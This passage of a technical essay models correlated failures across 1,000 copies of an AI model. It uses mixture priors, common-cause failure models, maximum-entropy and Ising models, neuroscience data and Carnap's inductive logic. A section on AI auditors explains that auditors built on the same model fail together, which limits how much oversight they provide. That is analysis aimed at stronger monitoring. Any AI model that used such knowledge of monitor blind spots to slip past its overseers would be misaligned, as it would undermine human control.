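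Each factor is the chance that the next copy succeeds if all the earlier ones did. The factors rise from 99% to 99.99% because a long run of successes suggests a low failure rate.

A week without failures is so likely because this prior puts about 68% of its weight on failure rates below 0.1%. It puts only about 2.6% on rates above 10%, but those rates account for much of the mean. An analyst who finds these implications implausible should change the prior, even if she accepts m = 1% and ρ = 0.1.

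### A prior with two possible states

A beta prior of this kind makes the failure rate a matter of degree. Someone who is worried about a specific defect may prefer a prior with only two possible rates. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that will make each copy fail with a probability of 90% this week. If it has no such flaw, each copy fails with a probability of 0.1%. The per-copy failure probability is then

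m = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00999

which is 1% for practical purposes. If p takes one value with probability w and another with probability 1 − w, its variance is w(1 − w) times the squared difference between the values:

Var(p) = 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.001)² = 0.0080

ρ = 0.0080 / (0.00999 × 0.99001) ≈ 0.81

If the flaw is present, it is practically impossible for all 1,000 copies to succeed. The probability of a week without failures therefore comes almost entirely from the other state:

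P(K = 0) ≈ 0.99 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99 × 0.368 ≈ 0.36

The table compares the two priors with independence.

| | Independent failures | Beta(0.09, 8.91) | Two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-copy failure probability, m | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Var(p) | 0 | 0.00099 | 0.0080 |
| Failure correlation, ρ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Standard deviation of K | 3.1 | 32 | 89 |
| P(K = 0), no copy fails | 0.00004 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
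| P(two given copies both fail) | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0081 |

The two-state prior has a much higher correlation than the beta prior, but a week without any failure is less likely under it. Even without the flaw, 1,000 copies with a rate of 0.1% produce one failure a week on average. The correlation depends mostly on the rare state in which about 900 copies fail, while P(K = 0) depends mostly on how low the rate is the rest of the time. (Mass failure has a probability of about 1% under the two-state prior, and about one in 20,000 under the beta prior.)

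*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a measure from survey sampling that makes such correlations easier to interpret. If n reviewers have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the average of their results varies as much as the average from n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent reviewers. By this measure, 1,000 copies are equivalent to about ten independent ones under the beta prior, and to between one and two under the two-state prior. Adding more copies hardly raises the equivalent number, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

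The choice between a smooth prior and one with a separate flaw state should depend on what could go wrong. Tests of different models offer some support for a separate state. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that all 67 models in its sample missed the same question 5.2% of the time, while a smooth model fitted to how often pairs failed together predicted 2.6%.

 That result rests on only 17 questions, and copies of one model may behave differently.

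*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) assumes that agents built from the same model all give the same result with probability ρ, and otherwise err independently. In the running example, this means the shared failure rate is 1 with probability ρm, 0 with probability ρ(1 − m), and m with probability 1 − ρ. The correlation between two copies' failures is then exactly ρ.

### Common-cause failure models in engineering

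Reliability engineers derived the same mathematics for pumps and valves. In 1981, George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan pointed out that when identical components share an uncertain failure rate, the mean of the squared rate exceeds the square of the mean rate, as in the earlier valve example. The ratio is 10.9 under the beta prior and about 81 under the two-state prior.

A simulation does not reveal the mistake if it also omits the correlation. Deng (2018) notes that without this correlation, the average of many simulated results is about the same as the result of a single calculation with mean inputs. Suppose a program draws a separate rate from the beta prior for each of the 1,000 copies. Each copy still fails with probability 1%, but the failures are now independent, and K goes back to 10 ± 3. Under the NRC guidance with the valve example, analysts should include the effect or justify leaving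 it out as negligible.

Even when engineers know a component's failure rate, one cause, such as a flood or a maintenance error, may make several components fail, which they call a common-cause failure. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables every component at once, and the rest are independent. This β is unrelated to the beta distribution. With m = 1% and β = 0.1, the common cause has a 0.1% chance of occurring each week, and it makes all 1,000 copies fail. In other weeks, each copy fails independently with a probability of about 0.9%. This is another two-state prior, where p is either 100% or about 0.9%. The correlation between copies' failures is 0.099, almost the same as β, as is usual when failures are rare.

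Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this model to AI agents and the AI auditors that check them. They show that adding auditors with the same underlying AI model cannot reduce the chance of a missed fault below the probability of the common cause. For the three copies that check payments, a β of 0.1 means that all three fail together in about one week in 1,000, and using a hundred copies would not lower that rate. For an auditor from the same model family, Ghanem and Al-Bander use a β of 0.90, which they assumed rather than measured. Joint failure would then have a probability of at least 0.9% per week, so the extra checkers would add almost no protection.

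They also acknowledge that the model is too optimistic in setting the correlation to zero when two systems share no components. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every program, and an analyst using a mixture prior can represent this by letting p depend on the difficulty of the week's tasks as well as on flaws in the AI model.

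The binomial failure rate model allows a common cause to disable only some components. It assumes that shocks occur at random times, and that each shock makes each component fail with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Components can also fail without a shock. If shocks occur about once in 100 weeks, each copy has a 90% chance of failing when one occurs, and copies otherwise fail at a rate of 0.1% per week, the model almost exactly matches the two-state prior above.

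The Marshall–Olkin model (1967) is more general because it allows a separate kind of shock for every possible group of components. Three copies have seven kinds: one for each copy, one for each pair and one for all three. The earlier example of ten companies, in which an error in one company's instructions disables its 100 copies, needs only ten kinds. A full model of 1,000 copies would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 shock rates, far too many to estimate. If the copies are exchangeable, a shock's rate depends only on the size of the group it hits, so 1,000 rates are enough.

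Some exchangeable versions of the Marshall–Olkin model are not mixtures over p. For example, if every shock disables exactly two randomly chosen copies, and copies fail in no other way, then the number of failures can never be exactly one. In a mixture, exactly one failure is impossible only if p is always 0 or 1. But then exactly two failures out of 1,000 copies would also be impossible, whereas a single shock causes exactly two.

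The alpha-factor model starts from records of past failures instead of assumptions about shocks. The factor αₖ is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly k components. Suppose a company runs four copies, and 95% of events involve one copy, 3% involve two, 1% involve three and 1% involve all four. The average event involves 1.08 copies. If each copy fails in 1% of weeks, there are 0.04 copy failures per week, or 0.04/1.08 = 0.037 events per week. One event in 100 involves all four copies, so all four fail together about once in 2,700 weeks. If the copies failed independently, that would happen once in 100 million weeks.

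Analysts usually represent uncertainty about the true fractions with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several fractions that sum to one. For the four copies, Dirichlet(9.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) has the means given above. Its parameters add up to 10, so it carries about as much weight as ten observed events. *A robust Bayesian approach to modeling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* calls this total the learning parameter and finds values from 1 to 10 reasonable. It also considers ranges of priors instead of a single one, which helps when the records contain no events of a certain size.

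The Idaho National Laboratory's *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* estimates industry-wide priors for nuclear plants from events between 1997 and 2015. Such records would be harder to use for 1,000 copies, because there would be 1,000 fractions to estimate and most event sizes would never have occurred. A model with two or three parameters is more practical, but its results depend heavily on the form the analyst chooses.

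All of these models can describe failures in one week, but over longer periods the risk depends on whether the shared cause persists, as in the SketchyBot argument. The risk of at least one mass failure in a year is still about 1% if the 1% in the two-state prior is the chance of a permanent flaw, but about 41% if it is the chance of a new shock each week. The analyst therefore has to specify separately how p changes over time.

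### When copies are not interchangeable

Copies stop being exchangeable once the analyst knows something relevant that distinguishes them, such as their tools, instructions or model version. If half of the copies run a new version but she doesn't know which half, swapping two copies still doesn't change her probabilities.

A hierarchical prior groups copies by their known differences. Copies within a group are exchangeable and share a failure rate. The group rates differ, but they all depend on a model-wide quantity called the parent. The covariance between two copies' failures is the variance of the group's rate if they are in the same group, and the covariance between the two group rates if they are in different groups.

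Suppose 500 copies answer e-mails and 500 edit software. The model has a typical failure rate, which is 0.5% with a probability of 90% and 5.5% with a probability of 10%. Each group's own rate is either half or one and a half times the typical rate, with even odds and separately for each group, depending on how good its instructions are. The possible group rates are as follows:

| Typical rate of the model | With good instructions | With poor instructions |
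|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (probability 90%) | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 5.5% (probability 10%) | 2.75% | 8.25% |

The mean rate is 1% in both groups. The covariance between the two group rates comes only from the typical rate they have in common:

Var(typical rate) = 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.055 − 0.005)² = 0.000225

The instructions add to the variance of each group's rate. They move it up or down by half of the typical rate, which adds a quarter of the mean squared typical rate:

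Var(group rate) = 0.000225 + 0.25 × 0.000325 = 0.000306

Dividing the covariances by m(1 − m), or 0.0099, gives a correlation of 0.031 for two copies in the same group and 0.023 for two copies in different groups. The standard deviation of K is 16.6. It would be 12.8 if the analyst gave each group its own prior and treated the groups as unrelated, and 17.8 if she ignored the groups and used a single shared rate with the same variance.

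The common parent matters most when an analyst might otherwise treat groups with different models as unrelated. In the main experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the weakest association was between two agents that worked in parallel and used models from different vendors. Its odds ratio was still about 18.5, compared with 1 for unrelated agents. Those agents had the same missions, so groups that do different work may be less closely linked.

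The analyst can add further levels, for instance one for each company and another for each set of instructions within it. Adding a level for each copy would not change a one-week forecast if, for a given group average, the copies' rates vary independently around that average. This is because each copy either fails or does not, and its chance of failing is the group's average rate. Separate rates for copies start to matter when the analyst follows the same copies over several weeks, since a copy that has failed once may be more likely to fail again.

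Choosing how strongly the parent distribution ties the group failure rates together is harder than choosing the groups. Two groups provide little evidence about how much failure rates vary between groups, so the correlation between their rates depends largely on the analyst's judgement.

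## Maximum entropy over the joint distribution: when it gives independence

A mixture prior requires an analyst to specify a whole distribution for the shared failure rate, and its shape can commit her to things she does not believe, such as the 65% chance of a week without failures under the beta prior. The maximum-entropy method requires only a list of constraints, which are the facts and judgements that the joint distribution must reproduce. She then chooses the distribution with the largest Shannon entropy among those that satisfy the constraints. If her only constraint is that each of the 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of failing, the method gives independent failures. It would give the same result even if the copies always failed together, because she has included no constraint on joint failure.

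### Shannon entropy and Jaynes's principle

The Shannon entropy of a distribution measures how much uncertainty it leaves about the outcome. If P(x) is the probability of a pattern x of failures and successes, then

H = −Σ P(x) · log₂ P(x)

The sum covers all the patterns, and entropy is measured in bits. An outcome that is certain has zero entropy, and a fair coin flip has one bit. A copy with a 1% chance of failing has only 0.081 bits, because its success is nearly certain.

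Joint distributions with the same m can have very different entropies. If the 1,000 copies fail independently, their joint entropy is 80.8 bits, 1,000 times the entropy of one copy. If a single flaw determines whether they all fail, the joint entropy is 0.081 bits, because one copy's result reveals all the others. The two-state prior has an entropy of about 16 bits.

In 1957, the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the largest entropy when the available facts are compatible with many. Larralde (2012), in *Maximum Entropy distributions of correlated variables with prespecified marginals*, quotes his claim that this "ensures that no unconscious assumptions have been introduced." The resulting distribution always has the same form:

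P(x) = (1/Z) · exp[λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …]

Each f is a quantity whose average the analyst has fixed. For example, f₁ could be 1 if copy 7 fails and 0 otherwise, which makes its average the failure probability of copy 7. Each λ is a number chosen to give its f the fixed average, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

At the maximum, the entropy cannot be increased by moving a tiny amount of probability from some patterns to others while keeping all the fixed averages the same. This requires log P(x) to be a constant plus a weighted sum of the f's, which is why the exponent has one term for each constraint and no others. Only one such distribution exists, provided the constraints are compatible with each other.

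### Constraints that leave the copies independent

With no constraints, the exponent has no terms and all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns are equally probable. The copies then fail independently with probability 1/2 each, like 1,000 fair coin tosses, and a mass failure occurs in about 49% of weeks. Nobody would forecast this for a product on sale, so even an analyst who feels completely ignorant must put some constraint on the failure rate.

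Suppose she states each copy's failure probability and nothing else. For two copies, the joint entropy is the entropy of the first copy's result plus whatever uncertainty remains about the second copy once one knows the first:

H(X₁, X₂) = H(X₁) + H(X₂ | X₁) ≤ H(X₁) + H(X₂)

Learning one copy's result cannot increase the average uncertainty about another's, and it leaves that uncertainty unchanged only if the two are independent. Likewise, the joint entropy of any number of copies is at most the sum of their individual entropies, and equals that sum only if all the copies are independent. *Understanding interdependency through complex information sharing* (Rosas, Ntranos and colleagues, 2015) uses the standard name "total correlation" for the difference between the sum and the joint entropy. The difference is 80.7 bits when 1,000 copies each have a 1% risk and a single flaw decides the result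 for all of them. Maximizing joint entropy also gives independence when the risks differ, as when some copies have a 1% risk and others 3%.

The analyst may instead state only the expected total, such as ten failures among the 1,000 copies. The exponent is then λK. Since K is the sum of the copies' yes-or-no results, exp(λK) is a product with one factor for each copy, so the failures are again independent. The factors all have the same form, so every copy has the same failure probability, 1%. An uneven split with the same expected total has lower entropy. If 500 copies never fail and the other 500 each fail with probability 2%, the entropy is 70.7 bits instead of 80.8.

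This result depends on measuring entropy over patterns. An analyst who cares only about the number of failures might instead maximise the entropy of K, with the same mean of 10. Each possible value of K then has 10/11 of the probability of the value before it. There is a 9% chance of no failures, the standard deviation of K is 10.5 instead of 3.1, and the failure correlation is about 0.01. The two results differ because an enormous number of patterns have 10 failures, while only one has none. *Pairwise maximum-entropy models and their Glauber dynamics* (Rostami, Porta Mana and Helias, 2016) shows, for a closely related model, that maximising entropy over patterns amounts to keeping the distribution of K as close as possible to that of the number of heads in fair coin tosses. Treating patterns as the basic outcomes is therefore also an assumption, and it favours independence.

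### Constraints on joint failure

Dependence appears once the analyst says something about copies together. Suppose she states, for every pair of copies, the probability that both fail. Let xᵢ be 1 if copy i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The distribution becomes

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp[Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ]

The second sum includes each pair once. The numbers hᵢ control how often each copy fails, and a positive Jᵢⱼ makes copies i and j more likely to fail together. Physicists call this an Ising model, after a theory of magnets in which each atom tends to align with others.

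The copies are independent in this model only if every stated pair probability equals the product of the two copies' own failure probabilities. In that case, the independent distribution satisfies all the constraints, and no other distribution with the same per-copy probabilities has as much entropy. If any stated pair probability differs from that product, the independent distribution violates a constraint. Stating that every correlation is zero therefore gives the same distribution as stating nothing about correlation, although only the first is a claim about the copies.

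If she states a joint probability for only one pair, those two copies become dependent and the other 998 remain independent. Two copies can also be correlated without a J of their own. *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (Schneidman, Berry and colleagues, 2006) describes such a case among nerve cells. Two cells had a correlation of 0.11 although their J was only −0.02, and a third cell had strong positive J's with both.

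Pair probabilities can also show no dependence when the variables are in fact dependent. In an example from Rosas and colleagues, two variables are fair coins and a third is 1 exactly when the coins differ. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. An analyst who stated the correct pair probabilities and maximized entropy would get three independent coins.

The stated values also have to be possible together. *Minimum and Maximum Entropy Distributions for Binary Systems* (Albanna, Hillar and colleagues, 2017) considers units that are each active 10% of the time, with each pair active together 0.94% of the time, slightly less than the 1% expected under independence. A distribution with these values exists for up to 150 units, but not for 151. Values of zero can also mislead. If two copies never failed together during testing and the analyst sets their pair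 probability to zero, the resulting distribution makes it impossible for them to fail together. Rostami and colleagues warn that such a distribution describes the recorded data correctly but is unreasonable as a prediction about anything new.

The analyst can go further and state the entire distribution of K. Maximum entropy then divides the probability of each total equally among the patterns that have it:

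P(x) = P(K = k) / C(N, k)

A distribution over the number of failures can represent any exchangeable dependence, including that of the single flaw. The failures are independent only if she states a binomial distribution. Maximum entropy adds only the assumption that, for a given number of failures, every set of that many copies is equally likely to be the set that fails.

Finally, she can include a shared flaw as a variable of its own, and state its probability and the copies' failure rates with and without it, as in the two-state prior. The joint entropy splits into two parts:

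H(flaw, copies) = H(flaw) + H(copies | flaw)

The flaw's probability fixes the first part. For each of the two states, she has stated only per-copy failure probabilities, so the second part is largest when the copies are independent given whether the flaw is present. Averaging over the flaw produces the two-state prior, so maximum entropy and mixture priors don't necessarily conflict. But if she includes the flaw without saying how it changes the failure rates, the method makes it independent of the failures, and the copies are again independent of each other.

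### Why independence comes from what the analyst left out

In all these cases, the only interactions in the result come from the constraints. Independence in the result therefore shows only that the analyst stated nothing that required dependence, and is not evidence about the copies themselves. *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* (2009) makes the same point about networks of nerve cells, where the real network has at least as much structure as the maximum-entropy model.

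Jaynes argues that any other distribution would include something the analyst did not state. This is correct for the patterns of which copies fail, since independence spreads probability over as many patterns as a 1% failure rate allows. But independence also concentrates probability so tightly around 1% of copies failing that it practically rules out mass failure, so it is hard to describe as free of assumptions.

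The analyst also knows more than she has listed. She knows that the copies have the same weights and may share undiscovered flaws, and that Bhardwaj and colleagues found strong dependence between two copies. The method cannot use this knowledge until she turns it into a constraint, such as a pair probability or a flaw with its own failure rates. (Independence also means that one copy's failure leaves the forecast for the others unchanged, which is a separate objection.)

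### What one pair probability implies for 1,000 copies

A single correlation seems the least she could add. Suppose she states m = 1% and ρ = 0.1 for every pair, so that two given copies both fail with probability 0.109%. All the h's are then equal, and so are all the J's. Rostami and colleagues give the distribution of the total for this uniform case:

P(K = k) = (1/Z) · C(N, k) · exp[hk + J · k(k − 1)/2]

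She would get the same distribution by stating only the mean and variance of K.

One can find its shape for a large deployment without solving for h and J. The joint entropy is the uncertainty about how many copies fail plus the uncertainty about which ones:

H = H(K) + Σ P(K = k) · log₂ C(N, k)

For 1,000 copies, the uncertainty about how many fail is at most 10 bits. The uncertainty about which ones fail grows in proportion to N, so it dominates in a large deployment. If r = K/N is the fraction of copies that fail and H₁(r) is the entropy of a single copy that fails at rate r, the uncertainty about which ones fail is approximately N times the average of H₁(r), and the problem is to maximize that average.

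The mean and the correlation together fix the average of r(1 − r):

E[r(1 − r)] = m(1 − m)(1 − ρ) = 0.0099 × 0.9 = 0.00891

H₁(r) depends only on r(1 − r), because a copy that fails 99% of the time is as predictable as one that fails 1% of the time. It is also a concave function of r(1 − r), meaning that its curve bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, its average is therefore largest when r(1 − r) never varies. Only two values of r allow that, some number x and its mirror image 1 − x. If w is the probability of the higher value, the constraints become

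(1 − w)x + w(1 − x) = m

w(1 − w)(1 − 2x)² = ρm(1 − m)

The solution is x = 0.9% and w = 0.1%. In 99.9% of weeks, about 9 of the 1,000 copies fail. In the remaining 0.1%, or about one week in 19 years, about 991 fail. *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity* (Macke, Opper and Bethge, 2010) derives the same two-peaked limit for large populations of nerve cells.

The second peak appears because it produces the required double failures with the smallest loss of entropy. Two independent copies would both fail only 0.01% of the time, and the constraint requires about eleven times that. Very rare weeks in which nearly every copy fails make up the difference, so the other weeks can stay almost as random as before. The entropy falls only from 80.8 bits to about 74.

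The beta prior from the previous section has the same mean and the same correlation, but its other properties are very different.

| | Independent failures | Pairwise maximum entropy | Beta(0.09, 8.91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure correlation, ρ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 80.8 bits | about 74 bits | below 58 bits |
| P(K = 0), no copy fails | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | 0.65 |
| P(three given copies all fail) | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
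| P(K > 500), mass failure | below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰ | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

An analyst who states only m and ρ has in effect assumed a shared flaw that has a 0.1% probability of being present and makes 99% of the copies fail if it is. Macke and colleagues observe that the pairwise distribution for a large population behaves much like a mixture of two independent distributions, and that a model with interactions among at most q units at a time behaves like a mixture of at most q independent distributions as the population grows. A smooth spread of failure rates, like that of the beta prior, requires interactions of every order.

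The 99% figure for the flaw's severity comes from the symmetry of H₁, not from anything the analyst said about the copies. If she believes that the worst realistic defect would affect a third of the copies, the pairwise distribution is inconsistent with that belief, and she has to add it as a constraint. Rostami and colleagues did something similar for nerve cells by adding a term that penalises patterns with more than 30% of the cells active, which removed the second peak. They justified the term by pointing to the brain's inhibitory cells, which quieten other cells when activity gets too high. A company could justify such a term if, for example, it had a reliable system that shut down the whole deployment after 300 failures.

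The answer for a few copies also depends on how many others the analyst includes. The three copies that check payments again each fail in 1% of weeks, with a correlation of 0.1. If she applies the method to those three alone, all three fail together in 0.045% of weeks. If she applies it to all 1,000 copies, any three of them fail together in 0.10% of weeks, although she has stated nothing new about the three. Larralde noted that, for variables in general, the distribution that a large maximum-entropy distribution implies for some of its variables need not be the maximum-entropy distribution for those variables alone. Mixture priors avoid this problem because the distribution for p doesn't depend on the number of copies.

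### Tests on nerve cells that fire together

Neuroscientists have tested pairwise maximum-entropy models against data for two decades. In a short enough time window, a nerve cell either fires or does not, so the same mathematics applies to copies that either fail or do not. A recording contains a very large number of windows, so researchers can check how often many cells fire at once.

Schneidman and colleagues recorded 40 cells in the retina of a salamander while it was shown films of natural scenes, and divided the recording into windows of 20 milliseconds. The correlations between pairs of cells looked negligible, with 90% of them between −0.02 and 0.1. Assuming independence was accurate to within a few percent for most pairs, but failed badly for all 40 cells together. Ten cells fired in the same window several times a minute, which would happen once every three weeks if the cells were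 independent.

They then fitted pairwise models to groups of ten cells. These models closed about 90% of the gap between the independent model's entropy and the true entropy, without using any information about three or more cells at a time.

They also tried a model in which the cells fire independently given what the film is showing, just as copies might fail independently given a shared input. This model had about 10,000 parameters, compared with 55 in the pairwise model, yet it did worse in 232 of 250 groups. The cells evidently had more in common than the film. Similarly, an analyst who conditions on one known flaw in the copies may still have omitted other shared causes.

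However, a pairwise model that fits ten cells well may not fit a thousand. *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models* (Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi, 2024) describes an earlier result that a pairwise model is certain to fit well when the expected number of active cells per window is far below one, whatever the true distribution. Three or more cells then fire together so rarely that errors about those events barely affect the fit. For copies with a 1% failure rate, the expected number of failures is 0.1 in a group of ten and 10 in the full deployment of a thousand. A good fit to ten copies would therefore be little evidence of a good fit to the full deployment.

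Azhar and Bialek (2010), in *When are correlations strong?*, argue that the early successes of pairwise models were not due only to weak correlations. They expanded the entropy in powers of the correlations, up to the fourth order, and found that the leading terms missed the effect on the network as a whole. Most pairs were weakly correlated, and together these correlations had a large effect. This suggests that the pairwise models had captured real collective behaviour, but it does not show that they would remain accurate in larger groups.

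### Where pairs were not enough

Larger recordings did reveal errors in the pairwise model. *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons* (Tkačik, Marre and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings of up to 120 cells in the salamander retina. The model predicted the number of simultaneously active cells well for groups of ten. With 40 cells, it began to miss the rare windows in which many fired. With 100 cells, its estimate of how often all were silent was off by nearly a factor of three, compared with a factor of about twenty for the independent model.

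Rostami and colleagues found the second peak in practice, using 159 cells from a macaque's motor cortex. The uniform version of the model, which they could solve exactly, develops a second peak when the population exceeds about 150 cells. In that peak, about 95% of the cells fire at once, which the researchers consider biologically unrealistic. The limiting formula above puts the peaks in nearly the same places.

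They almost missed the state in which most of the cells were active. Researchers usually fit the full model, with a separate J for each pair, by simulating it and adjusting its parameters until the averages match the data. Their first fit reproduced the data well. But when they ran the simulation for much longer, it jumped to that state after about two million steps and stayed there. The fitted model was therefore not the distribution they had been looking for. A company that fitted such a model to its copies could make the same mistake and overlook mass failure, which is the state that matters most.

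Theoretical work explains why pairs are often insufficient. Amari, Nakahara and colleagues (2003), in *Synchronous Firing and Higher-Order Interactions in Neuron Pool*, proved that when cells receive overlapping inputs, the fraction that fires can vary widely between time windows, and that this variation produces interactions among more than two cells. *A simple mechanism for higher-order correlations in integrate-and-fire neurons* (2013) reports the same effect in a more realistic model of how a cell accumulates input before firing. Copies of an AI model can also receive overlapping inputs.

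Macke and colleagues calculated the size of this effect in a model where each cell fires when its input exceeds a threshold and the inputs to different cells are correlated. With a firing probability of 10% and a correlation of 0.1, pairs account for 98.7% of the dependence among five cells but only 57% in a very large population. For five cells, raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.1 makes the part of the dependence that pairs don't account for about ten times larger. In large populations, complete silence is far more common in their model than in the pairwise model. The beta prior and the pairwise distribution differ in the same way for the 1,000 copies.

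Olsen and colleagues used data from four areas of the cortex in freely moving rats. In all four areas, pairwise models were excellent for fewer than 20 cells and generally worse for larger populations. Predictions of how many cells would fire together also became less accurate as the population grew, but they worsened less than the overall fit did.

Tkačik and colleagues kept the pair probabilities and added the distribution of K as a constraint, which requires only about 100 more numbers for 100 cells. Constraining every group of three cells would require 161,700. Adding the distribution of K roughly halved the average error in predicting how triples of cells fire together, even though it does not distinguish one triple from another.

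For 1,000 exchangeable copies, the distribution of K determines the whole joint distribution, including the probabilities for every pair and triple. But the distribution of K is hard to obtain. Olsen and colleagues recorded about 450,000 windows of 20 milliseconds in a few hours. The same number of one-week windows would take more than 8,600 years to record, so a company that wants to constrain the distribution before launch has to rely largely on judgement.

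## Whether a maximum-entropy prior can learn from experience

An analyst who has to rely on judgement before launch might hope to correct her mistakes once the copies are running. If her prior makes the copies independent, she cannot do so by ordinary conditioning. Suppose she stated only that each copy has a 1% chance of failing, which gave her independence, and she then sees the first 999 copies fail. Her probability for the last one is

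P(last fails | 999 failed) = m¹⁰⁰⁰ / m⁹⁹⁹ = m = 1%

After seeing 999 copies fail, she still gives the last copy a 1% probability of failing, just as she would if all 999 had succeeded. Her prior gave those 999 failures a probability of 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁸, yet they don't change her forecast. Under the earlier beta prior with ρ = 0.1, the same failures raise the last copy's probability of failing to 99.1%.

How much one failure reveals about another copy depends directly on the failure correlation. Dividing the probability that both fail by m gives

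P(copy 2 fails | copy 1 failed) = m + ρ(1 − m)

With ρ = 0.1, the failure of copy 1 raises the probability that copy 2 fails from 1% to 10.9%. An analyst who would consider copy 2 more likely to fail after copy 1 failed already believes, at least implicitly, that their failures are correlated.

### Equal weight on patterns or on counts

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty when he tried to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. His *On Inductive Logic* (1945) considers two ways of spreading probability before any observation. One gives equal weight to every "state-description", which specifies which individuals have some property. The other gives equal weight to every "structure-description", which specifies only how many individuals have it. For 1,000 copies that each either fail or don't, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ state-descriptions (the patterns) and 1,001 structure-descriptions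 (the possible values of K).

Carnap used an example with 101 individuals to show that giving equal weight to every pattern of which individuals have a property prevents learning. If the first 100 all have the property, only two patterns remain, one in which the last individual has it and one in which it doesn't. These have equal weight, so the probability that the last individual has the property is 1/2. It would also be 1/2 if 50 of the first 100 had the property, or none. Using this measure, he wrote, would amount to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future." He believed that Wittgenstein had defined probability this way in the *Tractatus* without examining the consequences.

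With no constraints, the maximum-entropy distribution gives equal weight to every pattern of failures across the copies. Fixing each copy's failure probability at 1% instead of 1/2 still doesn't let the analyst learn from experience.

If the prior instead gives equal weight to each count, "all 101 have the property" and "exactly 100 have it" have the same probability. The first is a single pattern, while the probability of the second is divided equally among 101 patterns. After 100 positive cases, the pattern in which the last individual also has the property is therefore 101 times as probable as the one in which it doesn't, so the probability that the last individual has it is 101/102, or 99.0%. In general, if s₁ of the s individuals observed so far have the property, the probability that the next one has it is (s₁ + 1)/(s + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

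Carnap preferred this measure and thought that only its consequences could justify the choice. One of these was that it allowed learning. He did not claim that the measure was more neutral. He rejected the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat hypotheses as equally probable when we have no reason to favour one, because it leads to contradictions. He also pointed out that structure-descriptions differ conspicuously in their logical features.

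Carnap's measure also depends on how finely one describes the individuals. If the description distinguishes k basic kinds and w of them count as having the property, the probability that the next individual has it is (s₁ + w)/(s + k). An analyst who records only whether a copy fails has two kinds, so her initial failure probability is 1/2. If she instead records seven yes-or-no facts about each copy's week, she has 128 kinds. If only one of them counts as failure, the initial probability is 0.8%, and observing one failure raises it to 1.6%. The extra distinctions lower both the failure probability and the correlation between copies, although she has learned nothing about the copies.

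Carnap later proposed a range of rules, controlled by a number λ. *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson, 2023) gives the simplest case, in which s₁ of the s individuals observed so far have a property and the probability that the next one has it is (s₁ + λ/2)/(s + λ). At λ = 0, the forecast equals the observed frequency, and at λ = 2 it follows Laplace's rule. As λ increases, the observations matter less and the rule approaches equal weight on patterns.

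If m replaces the starting value of 1/2, Carnap's rule gives the same forecast as a beta prior with a + b = λ. That prior's failure correlation is ρ = 1/(λ + 1), so choosing λ also sets ρ. The beta prior in the running example has λ = 9. Williamson complains that Carnap gave little guidance on which λ to use, and an analyst without data on joint failures has the same problem choosing ρ.

### The claim that a maximum-entropy prior never learns

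In *Inductive Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives an example that he credits to Jaynes. A monkey tosses ten balls into an urn, each independently red with probability 1/4. Someone draws three balls without putting them back, and all three are red. Updating the probability of each possible number of red balls in the urn and averaging still gives a 1/4 probability that the next ball is red, because the balls' colours are independent. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who starts with a maximum-entropy prior never learns anything, no matter how much evidence they observe.

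He compares the monkey's urn with two others. One contains exactly five red and five white balls. To fill the other, someone picked a probability at random between 0 and 1 and then made each of ten balls red with that probability. Before any draw, the probability of red is 1/2 for both urns. After three red draws, it falls to 2/7 for the first urn and rises to 4/5 for the second. Observed failures can also lower the forecast for the next copy. In the earlier deployment where exactly ten of the 1,000 copies receive a corrupted request and fail, seeing three failures reduces the next copy's probability of failure from 1% to 7/997, or about 0.7%.

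Whether a maximum-entropy distribution permits learning depends on whether its constraints link the copies. The pairwise distribution from the previous section has a stated correlation of 0.1, so one failure raises another copy's failure probability to 10.9%. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore too broad if it covers every distribution obtained by maximising entropy. In a reply to a commenter, he exempts methods that maximise entropy subject to constraints, which he says are "not literally maximum entropy." This exemption is also too broad, because the monkey's urn has maximum entropy subject to the constraint that each ball is red with probability 1/4, and it still permits no learning.

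Some readers also object that a maximum-entropy prior can learn from experience. They mean a uniform distribution over an unknown rate, such as the percentage of people who prefer A to B, which a survey would quickly change. They are right about that prior. A uniform prior for p gives each value of K the same probability, 1/1,001, so it is the same as Carnap's equal weight on counts. Yudkowsky has in mind the prior that maximises entropy over patterns, which gives each pattern equal weight.

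However, moving from patterns to rates does not guarantee learning. Suppose the analyst gives each of the 1,000 copies its own unknown rate and maximises entropy over the rates jointly, with a mean of 1% for each. The rates are then independent, so one copy's failure again gives no information about another's. The objectors' prior allows learning because it assumes that all copies share one unknown rate. That may be a good assumption for copies of one model, but it comes from knowledge about the copies, not from maximising entropy.

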